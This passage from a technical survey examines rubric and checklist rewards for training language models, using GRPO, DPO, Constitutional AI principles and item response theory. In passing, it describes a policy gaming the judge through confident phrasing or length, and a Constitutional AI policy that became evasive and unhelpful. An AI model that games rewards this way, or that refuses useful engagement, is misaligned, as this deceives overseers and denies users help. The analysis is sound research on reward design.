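Gunjal and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reward. Each run trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B for 300 GRPO steps, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The medical set has 20,166 prompts and the science set has 20,625, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. GPT-4o wrote the medical criteria and o3-mini wrote the science criteria, both using reference answers.

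They compared five rewards:

- a direct rating
- a rating against a reference answer
- a whole-checklist rating with criteria for that prompt
- a criterion sum over the same criteria
- a criterion sum over four generic criteria, which asked of every response whether it was correct, complete, concise and useful

The medical test was HealthBench, for which physicians wrote separate criteria for each of 5,000 conversations. The science test was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam. The whole-checklist rating did best overall, beating the criterion sum as well as the direct rating, which it beat by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond. The generic checklist did worse than the prompt-specific criteria.

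In a second experiment, the team set aside 1,000 HealthBench prompts for testing and trained on 3,500 of the others:

| Training | Score on the 1,000 test prompts |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Whole-checklist rating, model-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Whole-checklist rating, physicians' criteria | 34.8% |
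| Whole-checklist rating, model-written criteria, reference answer available to the writer | 35.9% |

The criteria in the judge's prompt account for the 12-point gap between the direct rating and the best whole-checklist rating. Part of that gap reflects information from the reference answers, but it was still 8.1 points when the model wrote its criteria without them.

The criteria could also have given the judge, GPT-4o mini, knowledge from a stronger model, since o3-mini wrote them. But in a similar experiment without reference answers, criteria written by GPT-4o mini itself led to a score of 32.7%, and criteria written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.9%. The judge therefore seems to benefit from a list even when the list doesn't come from a stronger model, possibly because both judge prompts require a rating without any written reasoning first. A list prepared in advance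 supplies some of that reasoning and applies the same standard to all 16 rollouts. A fairer comparison would include a direct rating from a judge that reasons before scoring, but none of the five rewards is of that kind.

HealthBench strongly resembles the training reward, because both score answers on prompt-specific criteria with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Overlap with the exact test criteria doesn't seem to explain the gain, since training on the physicians' own criteria did no better than training on model-written ones. The gain could still come from a general habit of covering more points. GPQA Diamond has no rubric, so its 7% gain is clearer evidence of better answers, though its confidence intervals only measure variation across ten shuffles of the answer options, not across repeated training runs.

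The advantage also varied with the judge. In another comparison, with the synthetic medical rubrics, the whole-checklist rating beat the direct rating by 2.6 points when GPT-4o mini was the judge. With Qwen judges of 32, 14 and 7 billion parameters, the differences were 0.8, 0.1 and 4.7 points. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help small judges most, but the 14-billion-parameter result doesn't fit that pattern well.

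In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found a gain that was smaller under a different judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instructions with about 7.4 expert-written criteria each, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On 81 validation prompts, Gemini's average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints, which they selected using those same prompts. When GPT-5.4-mini graded fresh responses on the same criteria, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant. They didn't train a policy on a single question, so the experiment can't show whether the criteria were better than an overall rating.

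### Criteria in view and separate scoring

Gunjal and colleagues' results are good evidence for showing the judge a list of criteria, but they don't support scoring each criterion separately. Adding up separate scores did worse than giving one overall rating based on the same list.

The criterion sum may have done worse for reasons other than separate scoring, because it also replaced a ten-point rating with yes/no verdicts and the judge's own weighting with fixed weights. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as brittle and hard to tune. A criterion sum with better weights might have matched the whole-checklist rating.

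The generic checklist's four criteria miss what a particular prompt requires, such as the safe dose of bicarbonate, and Gunjal and colleagues attribute its poor result to this. Four equally weighted yes/no verdicts also allow only five different rewards, so rollouts in the same group would tie more often.

### Checklists, reward models and a plain rating

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared checklists with a plain rating from the same judge and with a *reward model*, which is trained on preference data to give each response a single score.

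The researchers first had small models write answers of varying quality to 130,000 user instructions. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight. The same model scored responses on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 of these scores. For items that a program could check, such as whether a word appears, they also included the program's result in the average.

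The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response in a pair relative to the worse one. Unlike GRPO, DPO uses only which response scored higher. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one criterion.

The plain rating used almost the same judge prompt and also averaged 25 scores, but it had no checklist. Another version averaged four fixed ratings for instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty.

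| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| One overall rating | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Four fixed ratings | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
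| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The checklist came first on the first three benchmarks, which measure how many of an instruction's requirements a response meets. This is close to what the checklist rewarded in training. The Skywork reward model did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which compare whole responses with GPT-4's, and its lead on AlpacaEval was wide. The paper's title is therefore too broad, because the results support checklists for following detailed instructions but not for producing the answer that a judge prefers overall.

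The comparison with the plain rating is more convincing, because the policy trained on the checklist scored higher on all five benchmarks, including the two that aren't scored by counting the requirements a response meets. Training on the plain rating left the policy slightly below its starting point on every measure in the table. One example, a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, suggests why. One response was correct and another was a jumble of several languages, but the judge's plain rating was 100 for both. When the judge had to consider whether the translation was accurate and complete, its checklist scores were 95.2 for the correct response and 0 for the jumble. Averaging 25 plain ratings can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

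The checklist policy's reward also used program checks and many more judge calls than the plain rating, but neither seems to explain the whole gain. Without the programs, the policy met every constraint on 73.8% of FollowBench tasks, compared with 75.3% for the full method and 71.4% for the starting model. Reducing the number of judge scores per criterion from 25 to 3 made little difference on IFEval and InFoBench, but gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

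The quality of the checklist mattered more. When the model wrote the checklist from the instruction alone, without sample answers, the policy scored 76.9 on IFEval, slightly below the starting model, and 82.5 on FollowBench, about level with it. The InFoBench score was unaffected. A checklist that only restates the instruction may add little for a policy that already follows instructions fairly well.

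### General and specific principles

Before prompt-specific rubrics became common, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* whether one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of specific ones. They used the original Constitutional AI method of training a preference model on an AI model's choices.

The specific version had 20 principles, four for each of five traits such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. The general version had nine wordings of the humanity principle and drew one at random for each comparison, so it resembled a set of reworded questions about one broad quality. In the cleanest test, both versions labelled the same pairs of responses. For some traits, the general preference model recognized the harmless answer almost as well as the specific one. It did poorly on insistence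 on a personal identity, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. The general principle worked well only with preference models of 175 billion parameters, the largest size tested. That threshold comes from 2023 models, so it is weak evidence about current judges, which are far more capable.

Kundu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two policies on the same human judgments of helpfulness. For harmlessness, one policy was trained with the general principle and the other with the specific principles from the original method. Crowdworkers who chatted with both found the general-principle policy equally helpful and nearly as harmless. They chose between whole responses without seeing the training principles, so neither policy had the advantage of being judged on the principles it was trained with.

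A third policy was trained with the general principle but no helpfulness data. It became evasive after about 250 steps and grew steadily less helpful. The principle apparently covered harmlessness well but usefulness poorly, since a model can easily avoid harming humanity by refusing to engage.

A broad principle also leaves its interpretation to the judge. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses the risk that the model will interpret "good for humanity" from its training data and favour the perspectives best represented there, which developers may find hard to detect before deployment. Specific principles give more control in theory, but *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a trained model follows any one principle in its constitution. Later work has mostly moved towards criteria for individual prompts. Two studies support that move. Fixed generic criteria did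 worse than prompt-specific ones in Gunjal and colleagues' study, and on four of five benchmarks in Viswanathan and colleagues' study.

### Does a longer list help?

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) varied the number of rubrics used to guide a judge that compares images. For each pair of images with a known human preference, a model wrote $K$ candidate rubrics explaining the choice. Another model call checked whether each candidate led to the image people preferred, and a model merged those that did into a single rubric. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge then used this rubric to choose between new images, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

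| Candidate rubrics per pair | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 67.2% |
| 1 | 69.8% |
| 5 | 70.2% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 20 | 74.4% |

The judge gave one verdict whether the rubric drew on one draft rubric or twenty, and even a single draft covered several qualities. The result suggests that drawing on more drafts produces a better rubric.

The content of the rubric mattered more than the number of drafts. Adding examples of human preferences, with reasons, to the rubric-writing prompt raised accuracy from 70.2% to 85.0%. Most of this gain came from reducing the judge's tendency to choose images by position. With the images in reverse order, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 79.8%.

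These percentages measure only the judge's accuracy. The paper's image generators were trained with five candidates per pair, so it is unknown whether twenty would have produced better images. A more accurate scorer does not always train a better model. On RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer picks the better of two responses, the Skywork reward model was right on 89.9% of the harder chat questions and 98.1% of the reasoning questions. Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist scores were right on 80.7% and 88.5%, but the policy trained on them did better on three of five benchmarks. A scorer can do well on a benchmark where the differences are obvious and still have trouble separating two responses from the same policy.

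Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy on only the criteria labelled essential. It scored 34.9% on the 1,000 HealthBench prompts, compared with 37.2% for a policy trained on the full list. Essential criteria make up about 31% of the total in their medical dataset, so keeping only those may have removed around two-thirds of the list. The 2.3-point loss is hard to interpret because what appears to be the same full-list recipe scored 35.9% in the earlier table, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. Differences of a point or two may be variation between runs.

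### How much one comparison reveals about one criterion

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, make a theoretical case for asking about one criterion at a time. Suppose a judge compares two rollouts, and let $\Delta_m$ be the difference in their quality on criterion $m$. If the judge considers only that criterion, the probability that it prefers the first rollout is

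$$p_{\text{crit}} = \sigma(\beta\Delta_m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\beta$ is the judge's sensitivity to a difference in quality. A holistic judge responds to a weighted sum over all $K$ criteria. If criterion $m$ has weight $\alpha_m$ and the others together contribute $Z_m$, the probability becomes

$$p_{\text{hol}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\alpha_m\Delta_m + Z_m)\big).$$

Suppose a judge weights seven criteria equally and $\beta = 1$. Response A is two units better than response B on safe dosing, B is one unit better on each of two criteria about showing the calculation, and they tie on the other four. If the judge is asked only about dosing, it chooses A 88% of the time. If it is asked about all seven criteria together, it is equally likely to choose either response because the differences cancel.

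*Fisher information* measures how much a verdict reveals about $\Delta_m$. For a yes/no outcome it is $(p')^2/v$, where $p'$ is the rate at which the probability changes with $\Delta_m$ and $v = p(1-p)$ is the variance of the verdict. That rate is $\beta v$ for the single-criterion judge and $\beta\alpha_m v$ for the holistic one. A verdict on criterion $m$ alone therefore carries information $\beta^2 v_{\text{crit}}$ and a holistic verdict carries $\beta^2\alpha_m^2 v_{\text{hol}}$, which makes the ratio of holistic to single-criterion information

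$$\alpha_m^2 \cdot \frac{v_{\text{hol}}}{v_{\text{crit}}}.$$

When both probabilities are near one half, the ratio is about $\alpha_m^2$, or $1/K^2$ with equal weights. With seven equally weighted criteria, about 49 holistic comparisons would provide as much information about dosing as one comparison on dosing alone.

The derivation assumes that both judges have the same sensitivity $\beta$ and that neither is almost certain of its choice. It also holds the differences on the other criteria fixed, which favors the holistic judge, since in practice nobody knows whether dosing or something else decided its verdict. But it favors the judge asked only about dosing by assuming that this judge ignores everything else, which isn't true of a judge with a strong halo effect.

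A more basic objection is that the policy needs to learn which response is better overall, and separate questions may be no better for this than the same number of holistic comparisons. Asking about all seven criteria takes seven calls. If the criteria have equal weights, the errors are independent and the probabilities are near one half, the average of the seven answers carries seven times as much information about overall quality as one holistic comparison, but so do seven independent holistic comparisons. Separate questions would have an advantage if repeated holistic verdicts contained the same error, or if the judge's weights differed from the ones the developer wanted.

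### Training on one new criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues tested a method based on this argument. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. For each criterion, the judge compared every pair among eight rollouts, and a rollout's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest criterion had half the total weight, and the older ones shared the rest. The criteria were still combined into a single reward, so the method only partly avoids the theoretical problem with mixing them.

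The main comparison is with a whole-checklist score. The team also trained versions with only one of the two changes, and repeated some of the experiment on HealthBench:

| Reward | Fiction: win rate against starting model | HealthBench: improvement | HealthBench consensus subset: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, absolute score | 57.5% | 8.26% | 7.53% |
| Whole rubric, pairwise comparison | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
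| Criteria added one by one, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.40% | 23.87% |
| Criteria added one by one, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | 14.60% | 25.38% |
| Prompt-specific rubrics | not reported | 13.52% | 10.52% |

In fiction, most of the improvement came from comparing rollouts instead of giving them absolute scores. Adding criteria one by one raised the win rate by a further 4.3 points with pairwise comparisons and lowered it by 1.8 points with absolute scores. The 4.3-point gain is small given the theory that a holistic comparison over 13 criteria carries 1/169 of the information about each one. Three random orderings of the criteria gave win rates from 73.9% to 81.0%, so their order, or chance, can matter as much as adding them one by one.

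In the fiction test, GPT-5.2 judged which story was better without seeing the training rubric. This makes it a fairer test of rubric training than HealthBench, although its pairwise format resembles the pairwise rewards. Three professional annotators also preferred the full method's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, over 500 comparisons each. They didn't compare the full method's stories with those from the policy trained on a whole-checklist score, so we don't know which of those two people would prefer.

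On HealthBench, the one-by-one approach accounted for most of the gain. Motwani and colleagues suggest that HealthBench's criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are concrete enough for a judge to score without a comparison. But they built their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's own scoring rubrics, so the advantage over prompt-specific rubrics doesn't show that a general list would do as well on a test it wasn't drawn from.

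The HealthBench runs also changed two things at once, scoring the criteria separately and introducing them gradually. To isolate the effect of separate scoring, a developer could keep all 13 criteria active from the first step, state equal weights in both prompts, and change only whether the judge returns one score or 13.

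## Scoring a pattern of verdicts with item response theory

The weights in a criterion sum express someone's opinion of how much each criterion matters, not how well the judge's verdict on it separates good responses from bad ones. *Item response theory* (IRT) estimates that separation for each question and makes it possible to compare one good question with several mediocre ones. Psychometricians developed IRT largely from the 1960s and now use it to analyze international school tests such as PISA.

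### The curve for one criterion

IRT places responses and criteria on the same scale. If $z$ is the quality of a response, the *two-parameter logistic model* gives the probability that it meets a criterion as

$$P = F\big(a(z-b)\big), \qquad F(t) = \frac{e^t}{1+e^t}$$

The *difficulty* $b$ is the level of quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The *discrimination* $a$ is how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. With $a = 1$, a response one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time and a response one unit below it passes 27% of the time. With $a = 2$, the figures are 88% and 12%. Quality has no natural zero or unit, so researchers usually give it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

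*Item Response Theory*, a review of the field by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), sets out the assumptions of the basic model. There is a single underlying quality, and a better response is always more likely to pass each criterion. The model also assumes *local independence*, which means that among responses of equal quality, passing one criterion doesn't make passing another more or less likely. For example, if responses at $z = 0$ pass each of two criteria half the time, they should pass both a quarter of the time.

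Language research usually applies IRT with models as the respondents and benchmark questions as the items, but for a rubric, each response being judged is treated as a respondent and each criterion as an item. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) uses the same arrangement to put judgments of documents from different searches on one scale.

### What one sharp question is worth

For the logistic curve, the chance of passing changes with quality at a rate of $aP(1-P)$. The Fisher information in one verdict, the previous section's measure of how much it reveals, is therefore

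$$I(z) = \frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2P(1-P).$$

Under local independence, the information from several criteria adds up. This table compares one sharp question with two sets of four. The questions in the last column have difficulties of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and all the others have a difficulty of 0.

| Quality of the response | One question, $a=2$ | Four questions, $a=1$ | Four questions, $a=2$, spread out |
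|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

When quality equals the difficulty, doubling a question's discrimination gives as much information as asking four times as many questions. At any other quality, four questions with the original discrimination give more information than one with double the discrimination. When quality is more than about 1.7 units from the difficulty, even one of the original questions gives more.

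This is a problem in training because the policy's responses are supposed to improve. If the sharp question suits the policy at the start and typical quality then rises by two units, rollouts pass it 98% of the time and 86% of groups of eight are ties. A developer who can use only one yes/no question should choose one that about half the current rollouts pass, and replace it as the policy improves.

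Making the question sharper doesn't help. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, point out that as $a$ grows, the information at $z = b$ grows without limit, but at any other level of quality it falls to zero. An extremely sharp question shows only whether the response's quality is above or below $b$.

A rating from 1 to 10 is less limited. Choi and colleagues use a *graded response model*, in which the judge gives a score of $k$ or higher once its estimate of quality passes the threshold for $k$. Ten possible scores require nine thresholds. With only two possible scores, the model reduces to the two-parameter model. A single rating can therefore distinguish rollouts over a wide range of quality if the judge uses the whole scale. If almost every rollout gets a 7 or an 8, most of the thresholds separate few or no rollouts.

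High discrimination also depends on a consistent judge, because a verdict that changes from call to call flattens the curve. *RAR^2* (2026) argues that a useful rubric reward needs verdicts that are stable for each response and differ between responses. Its method judges each response several times and compares the variation within responses with the variation between them. A judge that always prefers bullet lists would meet both requirements, so this check can't replace a comparison with correct verdicts.

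### From verdicts to a reward

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) turns item response theory into a training reward called Rubric Response Theory (RRT). The judge gives a yes or no on each criterion, as it does for a criterion sum. RRT then estimates the level of quality that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts.

It needs a difficulty and a discrimination for every criterion, which a small network predicts from the text of the prompt and the criterion. Let $c_j$ be 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $P_j(z)$ be the probability from that criterion's curve. By local independence, the probability of the whole pattern, called the *likelihood*, is a product:

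$$L(z) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} P_j(z)^{c_j}\,\big(1-P_j(z)\big)^{1-c_j}$$

Each pass contributes $P_j$ and each failure contributes $1-P_j$. If a response passes everything, this product keeps rising as $z$ rises, so the likelihood alone would give it infinite quality. RRT therefore adds a *prior*, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 that represents what one would believe about quality before seeing any verdicts. The reward is the most probable quality given both, known as the *posterior mode*:

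$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \left[\log L(z) - \frac{z^2}{2}\right]$$

GRPO then uses $\hat z$ in place of the weighted sum. Passing an additional criterion always raises the reward if nothing else changes.

Take three criteria from the bicarbonate rubric and suppose that they all have a discrimination of 1. Mentioning caution is easy ($b=-1$), using the patient's values is of medium difficulty ($b=0$), and recommending the safe dose is hard ($b=1$). Here are four new rollouts, with the criterion sum based on the earlier weights of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The last two columns give $\hat z$ for the logistic curve and for the *normal curve*, which replaces $F$ with the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$:

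| Rollout | Caution | Patient's values | Safe dose | Criterion sum | $\hat z$, logistic | $\hat z$, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.30 | −0.34 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

The logistic curve gives E and F the same reward. At the posterior mode, the slope of the bracketed expression above is zero, which for the logistic curve means

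$$\sum_j a_j c_j = \sum_j a_j P_j(\hat z) + \hat z.$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat z$ for every rollout of the prompt. Logistic RRT therefore ranks the rollouts in the same order as $\sum_j a_j c_j$, a criterion sum that weights each passed criterion by its discrimination. Difficulty can change how far apart the rewards are, but not their order.

With the normal curve, difficulty affects the order too. The difference between passing and failing criterion $j$ then adds $a_j s(u_j)$ to the slope, where $u_j = a_j(z-b_j)$ and

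$$s(u) = \frac{\phi(u)}{\Phi(u)\,(1-\Phi(u))}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the normal density. The value of $s$ is 1.60 when quality equals difficulty, 1.81 at $u = 1$ and 2.43 at $u = 2$, so verdicts on criteria far from the response's level carry more weight. Surprising verdicts carry the most, such as a pass on a hard criterion for a weak response or a failure on an easy criterion for a strong one.

This can reverse the ranking of two responses when the same content is added to both. H, which gets only the dose right, scores higher than G, which only mentions caution. Adding the patient's values to H gives F, and adding them to G gives E, but E scores higher than F even though it misses the safe dose. If a group contains four rollouts like E and four like F, GRPO normalizes their scores of 0.34 and 0.25 to advantages of +1 and −1. This trains the policy away from the safe dose as strongly as the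 weighted criterion sum would have trained it toward the safe dose.

Yazdani and colleagues chose the normal curve because it can separate rollouts with equal totals. When they set all discriminations to 1, the normal curve separated 83.3% of pairs with equal pass counts on a medical dataset and 39.3% on a science dataset, while the logistic curve separated none. The normal curve never ranked a rollout with fewer passes above one with more, so in those data it effectively only broke ties in the pass count. Breaking more ties is useful only if the new order is right, and the example shows that it may not be.

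In theory, too, IRT may not add much, because a count of passes is already a reasonable way to rank responses. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) explain in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* that, under the three assumptions above, average quality rises with the number of passes. If all the curves are logistic with equal discrimination, that number contains all the information the verdicts give about quality. IRT can still improve on the count when discriminations differ.

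### Choosing which criterion to judge next

The same information function can reduce the number of judge calls. Computerized exams have long used it to choose each question based on the examinee's answers so far. RRT uses it to choose criteria for a whole group of rollouts. It starts by treating every rollout as average, adds up the information each criterion would provide across the group, and has the judge score all the rollouts on the criterion with the highest total. It then updates the quality estimates and repeats until the budget runs out.

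Suppose four rollouts all have an estimated quality of 1. With logistic curves, a sharp criterion with $a = 2$ and $b = -1$ gives a total information of only 0.28, because all four will almost certainly pass. A blunter criterion with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ gives 1.00, so RRT would select it. The information formula for normal curves is slightly different, but information still peaks at $b$, and the peak's height is still proportional to $a^2$.

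This method of selection is least reliable at the start. A criterion that looks most informative at the estimated quality may be useless at the true quality, as Chen and colleagues note. Chang and Ying recommend asking less discriminating questions early and saving the more discriminating ones until the estimate has improved.

Yazdani and colleagues measured how many criteria RRT could skip while keeping an average correlation of 0.95 between its GRPO advantages and those from the full rubric. On rollouts from trained policies, adaptive selection could skip 21.0% of criteria and random selection could skip 10.0%, so agreeing this closely with the full rubric still required most of the verdicts.

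Larger cuts were possible during training. With half the criteria, RRT's average score across four datasets was within 0.1 points of a criterion sum that used all of them. Judge requests fell by 49% compared with full judging on the medical and science datasets, and a medical training step took 1,787 seconds instead of 2,336. But RRT with full judging and the same criterion parameters had scored 1.2 points higher than the criterion sum, so halving the criteria lost nearly all of that gain. When half the criteria were chosen at random, RRT scored only about 0.4 points below the fully judged criterion sum, so choosing them carefully accounts for a small part of the result.

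If criteria are selected by information, the judge will also rarely check for the overcorrection pitfall when almost every response avoids it, because that criterion then provides very little information. The policy could start making the mistake without losing any reward, and average scores can hide the problem. A developer should always have the judge check criteria that describe dangerous errors, however uninformative they seem.

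### Results in training

The main experiments compared RRT with the weighted criterion sum, changing only the reward. Each training step used eight rollouts for each of 32 prompts, and the judge was GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off. The scores below are the percentage of criteria met on test prompts, averaged over two medical and science datasets from one source, the science dataset from Gunjal and colleagues, and RubricBench, which has human-written rubrics.

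| Policy | Before training | Criterion sum | RRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 49.5 | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.4 | 53.7 | 53.8 |

RRT, the more complex reward, gained 1.7 points over the criterion sum on one policy. It made almost no difference on the other two, which learned most from the rubrics and improved by about 10 points. Each result comes from a single training run, and the confidence intervals cover only variation between prompts, so a second run could easily change a 1.7-point gap.

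On Qwen3.5-4B, RRT's formula for combining verdicts seems to contribute little without good estimates of each criterion's difficulty and discrimination. When Yazdani and colleagues set every discrimination to 1 and based difficulty on observed pass rates, RRT scored between 73.4 and 73.6, about the same as the criterion sum. Using a network to predict both parameters from text raised the score to 74.6, and updating the network during training raised it to 75.1.

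The gain was larger on difficult criteria. On the medical and science datasets, RRT beat the criterion sum by 2.8 to 5.6 points in every group of criteria that the original Qwen3.5-4B policy failed at least a quarter of the time. This is encouraging for a reward meant to keep improving a policy that already meets the easy criteria, but the result comes from the same single runs.

A higher share of criteria met doesn't show that a reward resists exploitation. The test scores come from the same kind of rubric verdicts as the reward, and GPT-5.5 is the only judge described in the experiments. A policy that learned to pass criteria by phrasing things confidently would score higher in both training and testing. RRT also did slightly better on HealthBench and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, but both also score responses against criteria. Showing resistance would require a reference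 judge or human raters to check whether the responses had improved as much as the reward.

RRT's median response was shorter than the criterion sum's in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset. For Qwen3.5-2B, the average of these medians grew by 21.7% under RRT and by 133.7% under the criterion sum, although the two methods' test scores were nearly equal. RRT may therefore encourage less padding, but the experiments don't establish why.

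Yazdani and colleagues also tested RRT with deliberate judge errors, using a version that fits difficulty and discrimination separately for each rubric. They scored how closely the advantages from corrupted verdicts matched those from the original verdicts, with 100 as a perfect match, and compared RRT with an unweighted sum of the criteria. RRT scored 5.1 points higher on average when errors affected only 30% of the criteria. When the judge was lenient towards longer responses, it scored 1.2 points lower and was behind in all 19 comparisons.

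That difference follows from the model. If one criterion often disagrees with the rest, RRT can give it a low discrimination, so that it has little effect on the score. If a long response gets undeserved passes on many criteria, the verdicts agree and look like evidence of high quality, much as halo raises Cronbach's alpha. A policy that learns to raise the judge's verdicts on all the criteria without improving the response will produce this kind of error.

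### When there is more than one quality

To check local independence, Yazdani and colleagues fitted the model to 48 rollouts per prompt and tested whether verdicts on pairs of criteria were still related after accounting for quality. Fitted quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria, depending on the dataset. However, 12% to 17% of pairs had more or less leftover dependence than the model allows, compared with the 5% expected if the assumption held.

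Much of the excess came from criteria with similar wording. Among the most similar pairs, 14% to 24% were more closely related than quality could explain, against 10% to 12% expected by chance. Two such criteria partly repeat the same evidence, and the likelihood counts the shared part twice. Tests for people have the same problem. *Dimensionality and predictive validity of the HAM-Nat, a test of natural sciences*, a study of a medical school entrance test, lists overlapping content as one cause of this dependence between items and warns that the dependence inflates reliability. It can also make items seem to discriminate better than they do. In *Item response theory and differential test functioning analysis of the HBSC-Symptom-Checklist*, a study of health complaints in 46 countries, feeling low, irritability and nervousness had the highest average discriminations. The study attributes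 part of the variation in discrimination to such dependence.

The share of dependence that quality explains offers limited reassurance, because there was little dependence to explain. The average correlation between two criteria ranged from 0.04 on the medical dataset to 0.12 on Gunjal and colleagues' science dataset. When Yazdani and colleagues split rubrics into random halves and ranked the same rollouts with each half, the two RRT rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.25 to 0.28, where 1 means identical orders. Noisy verdicts or small differences between rollouts could cause this, but so could criteria that measure largely separate things. Halo also complicates the check, because a judge's general liking for a response would count as fitted quality.

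Items that measure separate parts of a trait are a problem for IRT itself, because the model treats answers to items as effects of the underlying trait, which is true of reflective items but not formative ones. *Psychometric properties of Short Form-36 Health Survey, EuroQol 5-dimensions*, a study of patients with chronic pain, describes IRT this way. If a formative criterion is unrelated to the others, the model gives it a low discrimination, however essential it is, because it is poor evidence about what the others share.

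The original bicarbonate responses show how weighting criteria by discrimination can reverse a ranking. Suppose the current rollouts differ mainly in how much working they show, so the three criteria about working (the formula, the steps and the patient's values) have a discrimination of 1.5 and the other four have 0.5. Response B, which recommends the dangerous full dose, passes two of the criteria about working and has a weighted total of 3.0. Response C passes the criteria on the safe dose, partial correction and the overcorrection pitfall, and has a total of 1.5. Logistic RRT would rank B above C, although the rubric's own weights gave C the higher reward.

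RRT's training procedure pulls discriminations towards 1, which would soften this effect. Yazdani and colleagues limit the method to rubrics whose criteria all indicate one shared target, and suggest that a version with several qualities could handle rubrics with trade-offs. IRT already has models with several underlying traits, but they produce several scores, and someone still has to decide how much each should count. For a rubric like the bicarbonate one, it would be safer to use IRT only to combine questions about the same part, such as the clarity of the working, and to set the weight of the safe dose by hand.

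## Estimating how well a judge question separates good answers from bad

Weighting criteria by discrimination helps only if the discrimination estimates are accurate. A model fitted to one judge's verdicts can give a high discrimination to a criterion that mostly detects long answers. To check for this, a developer needs a response bank with quality labels that don't come from the training judge. The developer has the judge answer the question about each response, gets experts to label at least some of the responses, and compares the verdicts with the labels. The developer then has to reword or remove questions whose verdicts match the labels poorly, and repeat the check as the policy changes.

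### Building the response bank

The bank should cover the range of quality that the judge will see during training. For a general question such as "Is this advice safe?", it might hold 200 responses, ten for each of 20 prompts. Two of each ten could come from a weaker model, two from a stronger one, and six from different checkpoints (saved copies) of the policy. Late checkpoints don't exist before training starts, so the stronger model's responses have to substitute for them.

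Some of the responses should be hard to judge. On an earlier version of the bank of science answers described above, Zhu found that judges' totals correlated with the correct ones at 0.99 to 1.00, which left no errors to study. The harder version often replaced a missing checklist element with a sentence that made a different claim on the same sub-topic. The judge then accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones. For the bicarbonate question, a useful distractor would mention 150 mEq and then recommend 780.

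Like the retest for reliability, the statistics below should compare responses to the same prompt, for example by first subtracting each prompt's average from its scores. A criterion written for one prompt can be tested only on that prompt's responses, and a single training group contains too few of them. Yazdani and colleagues calculated each criterion's pass rate on two separate sets of eight rollouts. For criteria with pass rates between 10% and 90%, the two rates correlated at only about 0.71.

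Ideally, experts should give each response an overall rating and also judge whether it meets the criterion. A reference judge is cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the training judge, so experts should check a sample of its labels.

### From pass counts to a slope

The simplest statistic is the *upper-minus-lower index*. Rank the 200 responses by quality, take the top and bottom 27%, which is 54 responses each, and subtract one pass rate from the other. If 45 of the top 54 pass and 18 of the bottom 54 pass,

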